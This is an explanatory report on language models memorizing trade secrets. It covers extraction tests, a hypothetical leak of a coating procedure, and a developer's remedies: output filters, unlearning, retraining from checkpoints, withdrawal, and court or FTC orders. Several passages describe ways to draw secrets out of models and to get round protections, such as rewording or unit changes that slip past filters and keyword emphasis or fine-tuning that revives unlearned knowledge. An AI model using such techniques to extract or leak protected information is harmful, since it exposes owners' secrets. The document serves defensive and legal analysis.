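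An agent takes two to five minutes to check each function by execution, so Meeus and colleagues looked for a faster method. The best one they found was to have a language model read both versions of a function and judge whether they did the same thing. This judge caught 68% of the equivalent functions and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. At the same false-alarm rate, text comparison caught at most 29%. Only about 2% of the functions in this test were equivalent, so in 5,000 functions the judge would find about 67 of 98 and raise 49 false alarms. An agent could then check all the flagged functions by execution. The judge's accuracy depended heavily on the wording of its instructions.

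For functions that a model reproduced in behaviour but not in text, the training data contained an average of 83 near-duplicates in meaning, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. This association does not prove that the duplicates caused the memorization, but it gives a developer good reason to look for files that explain the same method in different words.

#### How far the rates apply

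All the code came from openly available training sets, so none of the functions was known to be a trade secret. The rates apply to functions that a language model classified as ones an owner might want to keep private. A company's private code could have fewer near-duplicates and leak less.

The reference models are imperfect controls. Each tested model had trained on much more than the functions in the test, so some of the apparent memorization could be improved general coding skill. But some of the code was already in OLMo-3's pretraining data, so its reference model may have memorized functions that the test then excluded.

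The prompts also helped the models by including function signatures. A signature such as "curing_time(film_thickness, resin)" shows what a function is for, and an outsider would seldom know the signatures in a company's private code. However, the researchers made only one deterministic attempt per function. Hayes and colleagues' results suggest that repeated sampling would find more, though it might also produce more matches from the reference model.

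### A test for the coating procedure

A 12-page document can't be run like a program. The developer could cure panels with the settings the model suggests, but good panels would show only that the settings work, not where the model learned them.

The nearest equivalent is a set of questions whose answers depend on the secret, such as what schedule to use for a thicker film or which settings cause blisters. A coatings specialist would write the questions and decide beforehand how close an answer must be, so that nobody can adjust the standard after seeing the results. The tester would put each question many times to the trained model and to a reference model not trained on the file. If both suggest 165 °C, the temperature is probably common knowledge or easy to infer. If only the trained model suggests it, and also gives the company's unusual holding times, memorization is a much more likely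 explanation.

The developer could also adapt the exposure score by ranking 165 °C among the 151 whole-number temperatures from 100 to 250 °C, which makes the highest possible score about 7.2 bits. Unlike a canary, the real temperature isn't random, so even a model that has never seen the file may rank it highly. The relevant measure is therefore how much higher the trained model's score is than the reference model's.

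The engineer's spreadsheet is a partial exception, because a formula that calculates oven time from film thickness can be run. The tester could enter ten thicknesses and compare the results with the model's answers, much as Meeus and colleagues did with code.

The coating company would struggle to run any of these tests alone. It has no access to the earlier versions of the model that would make the best controls, and it might disclose its settings to the developer by including them in the questions. Nobody appears to have published such a test for a manufacturing procedure, so neither side has a known error rate to rely on.

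### What a clean result means

If a tester samples 3,000 answers to one prompt and none contains the secret, they can be about 95% confident that the prompt produces it less than 0.1% of the time. That may not be low enough for a popular chatbot. A secret with a 0.01% chance of appearing in each answer would go undetected in the same test 74% of the time, but would appear about ten times in 100,000 answers.

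A test that finds no leaks applies only to the version of the model and the kinds of question tested. A different prompt or fine-tuning might still draw out the secret. The result also is not evidence that the developer never used the file. Pythia, for example, recalls Harry Potter poorly even though it was trained on the text. A developer that reports no leaks should therefore state which prompts it tried, how many samples it took and what counted as a match, because the claim means little without those details.

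No public case appears to show that a model learned an employer's secret in training and then revealed it to someone else. Tishler's warning is based on what happened with books. Samsung's engineers disclosed code to OpenAI, but there is no sign that ChatGPT repeated it to others. The Enron results come closest because they involve a real company's internal messages, but those messages were public long before anyone trained Pythia on them. An access key recovered from a chatbot may belong to a company, but if a programmer had left it in a public repository, the company had already exposed it.

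This offers little reassurance, because a competitor that got a useful setting from a chatbot would have no reason to announce it and might not know that it was anyone's secret. The owner would have to come across the answer, recognise it and rule out every other source. A convincing case would need a document that had never been public, the developer's record of training on it, and an answer that contained the document's unusual details and that a reference model could not produce.

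## What to do when a secret is found in a trained model

Suppose the coating company writes to a developer in June. One of the company's engineers asked the developer's chatbot about a blistered panel and got back the company's own curing schedule, including its unusual holding time. The developer, which released the model in March, doesn't know whether it ever had the file.

The developer's lawyers should first suspend any automatic deletion that could destroy evidence. That covers the file, the datasets, the training logs, the saved versions of the model and any conversations in which the settings appeared.

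The developer then looks for the file. The coating company can send a digital fingerprint of the procedure, without revealing the procedure itself, for the developer to compare with its intake records. A retyped copy wouldn't match the fingerprint, so an outside expert bound to confidentiality would have to search the text. A match identifies the batch, and the developer then has to trace everywhere that batch went. The procedure could be in a fine-tuning set, a training environment's answer key, a searchable library, or examples that another model wrote from it.

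Next, the developer removes the batch from every library and planned training run. It should also put a temporary filter on the chatbot that day, before it knows whether the company is right, because a filter is easy to add and remove. It can then use extraction tests to check whether the model reproduces the settings and an earlier version doesn't. If the model doesn't reproduce them, the developer still has to stop using the file, but it has a good argument for keeping the model.

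Once the developer has chosen a remedy, it should tell the coating company what it found. It should also tell the vendor, which may have sold the same batch to others, and any customers who downloaded or fine-tuned the model. These notices should identify the file without repeating the temperatures, which should also be kept out of public court filings. Law360's *Mallet Wins Injunction On Release Of Baking Product Secrets* reports that a judge ordered a company to pay $11.4 million in legal bills for sharing copied material in publicly accessible court documents.

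### Keeping evidence and deleting the file

The coating company wants the developer to delete the procedure, but it also needs the procedure, the logs and the model to prove its case. A developer that deletes everything the day it gets the letter may look as if it is hiding something. In July 2026, newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright asked a court to sanction it, alleging that it had deleted key evidence and misrepresented its ability to search its training data, according to Copyhype (2026). A developer that can't show what it deleted will struggle to answer similar allegations.

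The usual solution is for an outside lawyer or a neutral expert to take a sealed copy of the file, the logs and the model's weights before the developer deletes its working copies. Apple's trade-secret suit against OpenAI, which concerns consumer hardware, has moved toward this approach. Law360's *Apple Gets Expedited OpenAI Discovery In Trade Secret Case* reports that a federal judge called Apple's worries about preserving evidence "well-taken". OpenAI then agreed to collect forensic images (complete copies) of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*.

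The two sides should agree in writing on who holds the sealed copy, who may open it and when the holder destroys it. Otherwise the copy could still exist after the dispute ends, and someone could steal it.

### The possible remedies

The times and costs in this table are rough, and they assume a large model that runs on the developer's own servers.

| Remedy | Speed | Cost | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
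| Output filter | Hours to days | Low | The secret stays in the weights, and reworded answers may pass |
| Unlearning | Days to weeks | Moderate, plus some loss of ability | Often a recoverable trace |
| Deleting a removable module | Hours | The module's other knowledge | Little, if no other part trained on the file |
| Retraining from an earlier checkpoint | Weeks to months | Depends on when the batch entered | Nothing from that batch, if the records are right |
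| Retraining from scratch | Months | The whole training bill | Nothing from any file the developer can find and leave out |
| Withdrawal | Hours | The model's revenue | Copies that others have downloaded |

A developer will often combine them, with a filter now and a clean model later.

### Output filters

An exact-match filter compares the model's answer with protected text. The developer cuts the protected text into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and stores a fingerprint of each run. As the model writes, software computes the fingerprint of the latest eight words and checks it against the stored ones. If it finds a match, the software stops the answer or makes the model try again.

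This would catch "Hold the panel at 165 °C for 20 minutes." It would miss "Twenty minutes at 165 degrees is enough", which shares no run of eight words with the original. Xiong and colleagues describe a looser comparison that counts how many edits separate two passages. It catches small changes but misses a full rewording. The developer could instead block any answer that combines the resin's name, 165 °C and 20 minutes. This suits a trade secret much better, though a user could get round it by asking for the temperature in Fahrenheit.

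Filters usually act on text that the model has already produced, but *ISACL* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that acts before the model starts writing. The researchers trained a small classifier on the internal numbers that a language model computes as it processes the whole prompt. The classifier predicts whether the continuation would closely copy a protected book, and it can also consult a database of protected passages. If it predicts a copy, the software can stop the model from writing it.

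With the database, the classifier was right 94.5% of the time on Llama 3.1 70B and 77.1% on the 8B version. It took 0.14 seconds per prompt on the larger model, while generating a continuation and then checking it took 1.68 seconds. But the accuracy figures come from an easy version of the task, because the researchers kept the 30% of continuations most like the original and the 30% least like it, and discarded the ambiguous ones in between. They also list paraphrase as an unsolved problem, so the method doesn't yet fix the main weakness of exact matching.

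Leaks are also much rarer in real use than in that test. If one prompt in 10,000 would draw out the procedure and the classifier wrongly flagged 5% of the others, it would block about 500 harmless answers for each leak it stopped. A developer could block fewer harmless answers by running the classifier only on questions about coatings.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not seen certain data. Most methods fine-tune the model on the material it should forget, along with text it should still handle well. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) names two common methods.

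Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the text in the file less likely instead of more likely. It has no natural stopping point, so it can keep damaging the model long after the model has become unlikely to produce the secret.

Negative preference optimization treats the secret as an answer to avoid and weakens its push as the answer becomes rarer. It reduces

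(2/β) × log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where p is the model's current probability for the text, p₀ is its probability before unlearning and β controls how quickly the push fades. With β at 1, the push starts as strong as gradient ascent's and falls to 18% of that strength once p is a tenth of p₀.

A third method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, disrupts the model's internal processing of a whole subject until its answers are close to random. Developers might use it for weapons knowledge, but it is unsuitable for removing one coating procedure because it would also ruin the model's answers to customers' other questions about coatings.

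#### How often the knowledge comes back

The best comparison for an unlearned model is one that never trained on the material. *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) explains that the TOFU benchmark allows this comparison by fine-tuning models on invented facts about fictitious authors. The paper also notes that an early attempt to make a model forget the Harry Potter books left traces of them, which later analysis found.

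*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tests six mainstream unlearning methods on three models. The methods seemed to work mainly by making the models pay less attention to keywords in the prompt. Much of the knowledge returned when the researchers emphasised those keywords, without changing the weights. Methods that did more than reduce this attention tended to ruin the model's general performance. This is worrying for the coating company because a customer could accidentally supply the right emphasis by repeating the resin's name.

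Later training can also bring knowledge back, even when the new text is harmless. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* identifies syntax, or sentence structure, as a cause. If that is right, a customer who fine-tunes the model on its own oven manuals might revive the coating company's settings, because manuals share many sentence patterns. Researchers are trying to make unlearning withstand later training, for example in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026).

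The most dramatic recoveries of unlearned knowledge need careful interpretation. *Representational Inertia* (2026) describes copying internal signals from the original model into the unlearned one partway through its processing. In a model unlearned by misdirection, this returned accuracy on the forgotten subject to the original model's level, even though the copied signals still had to pass through two altered layers. But the paper acknowledges that the original model may have supplied the knowledge. An outsider with only the unlearned model also couldn't use this method.

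*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du et al., 2026), a survey, concludes that tests on a model are not enough to show that a secret has been removed once the model has outside memory or receives further updates. Both are true of most commercial assistants. A developer should therefore describe unlearning to the coating company as a way to make leaks rarer, and repeat its tests after every update.

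Unlearning is also legally awkward, because to make the model forget the procedure, the developer has to train on it again, this time knowing which company it belongs to. The developer should get that company's written consent first.

### Retraining

*Unlearning What Matters* calls retraining without the file the gold standard, but it is usually too expensive. In *The Deletion Remedy*, Wilf-Townsend (2025) quotes estimates of about $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and $191 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, both of which are now old models.

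The developer may not have to retrain the model from scratch. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and a checkpoint saved before the model trained on the batch containing the secret is unaffected by that batch. Suppose pretraining cost $100 million, post-training cost $5 million, and the developer kept a checkpoint after every tenth of pretraining.

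| When the batch first entered | Where the developer restarts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | The finished pretrained model | $5 million |
| 85% of the way through pretraining | The 80% checkpoint | $25 million |
| 15% of the way through pretraining | The 10% checkpoint | $95 million |
| Nobody knows | The beginning | $105 million |

The developer also loses weeks or months, during which its competitors release new models.

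A model is more likely to have retained a procedure that appeared in post-training than one that appeared once near the start of pretraining, and the post-training procedure costs far less to remove. Xiong and colleagues explain that later updates may overwrite what a model learned early, so the pretraining procedure has probably left little behind. Spending $95 million to remove it would be hard to justify.

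Some developers could prepare for this by dividing their data into shards and training a separate part of the system on each, so that a complaint affects only one part. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) says that this older approach generally doesn't work for models with billions of parameters. FlexOlmo's removable experts are a newer version of the idea.

### Withdrawal

A developer can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, though this will hurt businesses that built products on it. But the developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Wilf-Townsend points out that a court order requiring Meta to delete its Llama model would not ordinarily bind the people who hold the millions of existing copies. The developer can stop offering the weights and ask known customers to replace them, but some won't, and others will never hear the request. Anyone who keeps a copy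 has unlimited time to remove a filter or reverse unlearning. Developers therefore have a strong reason to test for secrets before releasing weights, while every remedy is still available.

### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, first ordered a company to delete models in 2019. The company, Cambridge Analytica, had deceptively harvested Facebook users' data and used it to train ad-targeting algorithms. The order covered any work product, including algorithms, that "originated, in whole or in part, from" that data. The FTC issued similar orders against the photo app Everalbum, over face recognition trained on users' pictures, and against the company formerly called Weight Watchers, over children's data. Its 2023 order against the camera maker Ring made an exception where deletion was "technically infeasible".

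The commission has not always gone that far. When it accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings, it restricted the company's future use of them but let it keep the models it had already trained.

These orders are a weak precedent for the coating company. They protected consumers rather than owners of trade secrets, and the models seem to have been specialised tools that depended heavily on the disputed data. Because the companies settled, no court had ruled on the FTC's power to order model deletion when Wilf-Townsend wrote. But the commission once warned providers of large models that secretly training on customers' data could lead to such an order, according to The Decoder. A business would have the best case if its provider broke its promises by training on the business's confidential prompts.

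The FTC now seems less keen on deletion as a remedy. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people view deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). The commission has also set aside a 2024 order against the AI company Rytr, and Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* treats that decision as a sign of a broader change.

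Companies still sometimes delete models because of the data used to train them. In April 2026 Clarifai said it had deleted 3 million photos from the dating site OkCupid and the face-recognition models it had trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). The FTC had settled with OkCupid and did not accuse Clarifai of wrongdoing, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. Clarifai was in much the same position as a developer that buys data from a careless vendor, and it deleted the models twelve years after receiving the photos.

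### Injunctions and language models

A trade-secret owner would more likely ask a court for an injunction. In August 2026, Apple sought one to stop OpenAI and two former Apple employees from acquiring, using or disclosing its secrets, according to Claims Journal's *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026). The judge said he was "highly likely" to grant it, and OpenAI volunteered not to use the information while the case continues, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). Engineers can keep such a promise by no longer using a drawing, but it is less clear what the promise would require of a company whose model had learned the drawing.

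No public order appears to have required a developer to delete a large language model over a trade secret. The closest rulings concern copyright. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o had memorized German song lyrics. It ordered the company to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. OpenAI appealed, so the ruling isn't final.

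In *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), LG München I treated memorized text in a model as a copy. It also accepted that an owner can prove memorization by comparing the original with the model's answer to a simple prompt. According to Conventus Law, the court acknowledged that removing training data is technically hard but left the developer to prevent further infringement. Conventus Law suggests filters, licences and retraining of future versions. A filter would stop the model from outputting the lyrics in the case, but it would not remove the stored copy that the court objected to.

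The coating company could use this argument for the wording of its 12 pages, which copyright may protect, but not for the temperatures. In July 2026, after its lyrics ruling, the same court also prohibited memorization in Suno's music generator.

American courts have been more cautious. In March 2025, a judge refused to stop Anthropic from training on song lyrics, partly because the publishers wanted the ban to cover an "enormous and seemingly ever-expanding" set of works, as quoted in Barry Sookman's *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments* (2025). Li argues in *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims* that vague legal terms like these, not technical limits, keep courts from ordering unlearning. The recovery tests suggest that the technical limits are serious too. The coating company would at least avoid the vagueness problem, because it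 can name one document and a handful of settings. It should probably start by asking for a filter and the preservation of evidence. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) expects such narrow measures to be easier for plaintiffs to win than a broad order to stop training.

### Whether deletion is out of proportion

Wilf-Townsend sets out the case for deleting the model as a deterrent. Companies take data to build things with it, so a company that gives up only the data keeps most of what it gained. It can also use its existing model to help train the next one. A large enough fine could deter it equally well, but courts struggle to put a price on this kind of harm, and a company that has paid may go on using the model.

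The objection to the FTC's wording is that it amounts to what Wilf-Townsend calls a "no bad bytes" rule, under which one unlawful file is enough to require the whole model's destruction. Shakespeare's complete works would make up about 0.000009% of the 13 trillion tokens that OpenAI reportedly used for GPT-4. The coating procedure, at roughly 8,000 tokens, would be less than one part in a billion. If the procedure's owner could demand the model's destruction, it could also demand an enormous settlement, regardless of what the procedure was worth.

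Wilf-Townsend argues that courts should weigh the developer's knowledge, the harm to each side and to the public, and the alternatives. A similar question arises when someone unknowingly builds a few inches over a neighbour's boundary. If the intrusion is small and removal is expensive, courts usually let the building stand and make the builder pay.

This seems right for a file that left no trace in a huge model. But the procedure's share of the training data is a poor measure of the harm, since one sentence can reveal the settings. If the model keeps repeating them and no filter reliably blocks them, the coating company's loss grows with every answer. Wilf-Townsend also suggests charging a fee each time the model produces protected material. This works better for songs than for secrets, because a song, unlike a secret, still has value after being repeated many times. Deletion is also much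 easier to defend for a small model that a developer tuned mainly on files it knew were stolen.

### What the intake records make possible

The developer's choices in June depend largely on what it recorded when the file arrived. If it recorded the batch and the date it entered training, it can restart from the right checkpoint, which might cost $5 million. If it kept the checkpoints but not the date, it can't tell which are clean and may have to pay to repeat the whole run. If it can't find the file, it can't remove it and retrain. Its remaining options would be a filter or unlearning, and both would require the coating company to hand over its procedure.

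Without a contributor code to find the engineer's other submissions, the developer might spend months producing a clean model and then reintroduce the same settings by training it on another of the engineer's files.

The records also affect what a court is likely to order. If a developer can show the supplier's answers, the reviewer's reasons and the date it stopped using the file, it has evidence that it acted innocently, which favours payment over deletion. Without records, it can't prove that the file played a small part in the model.
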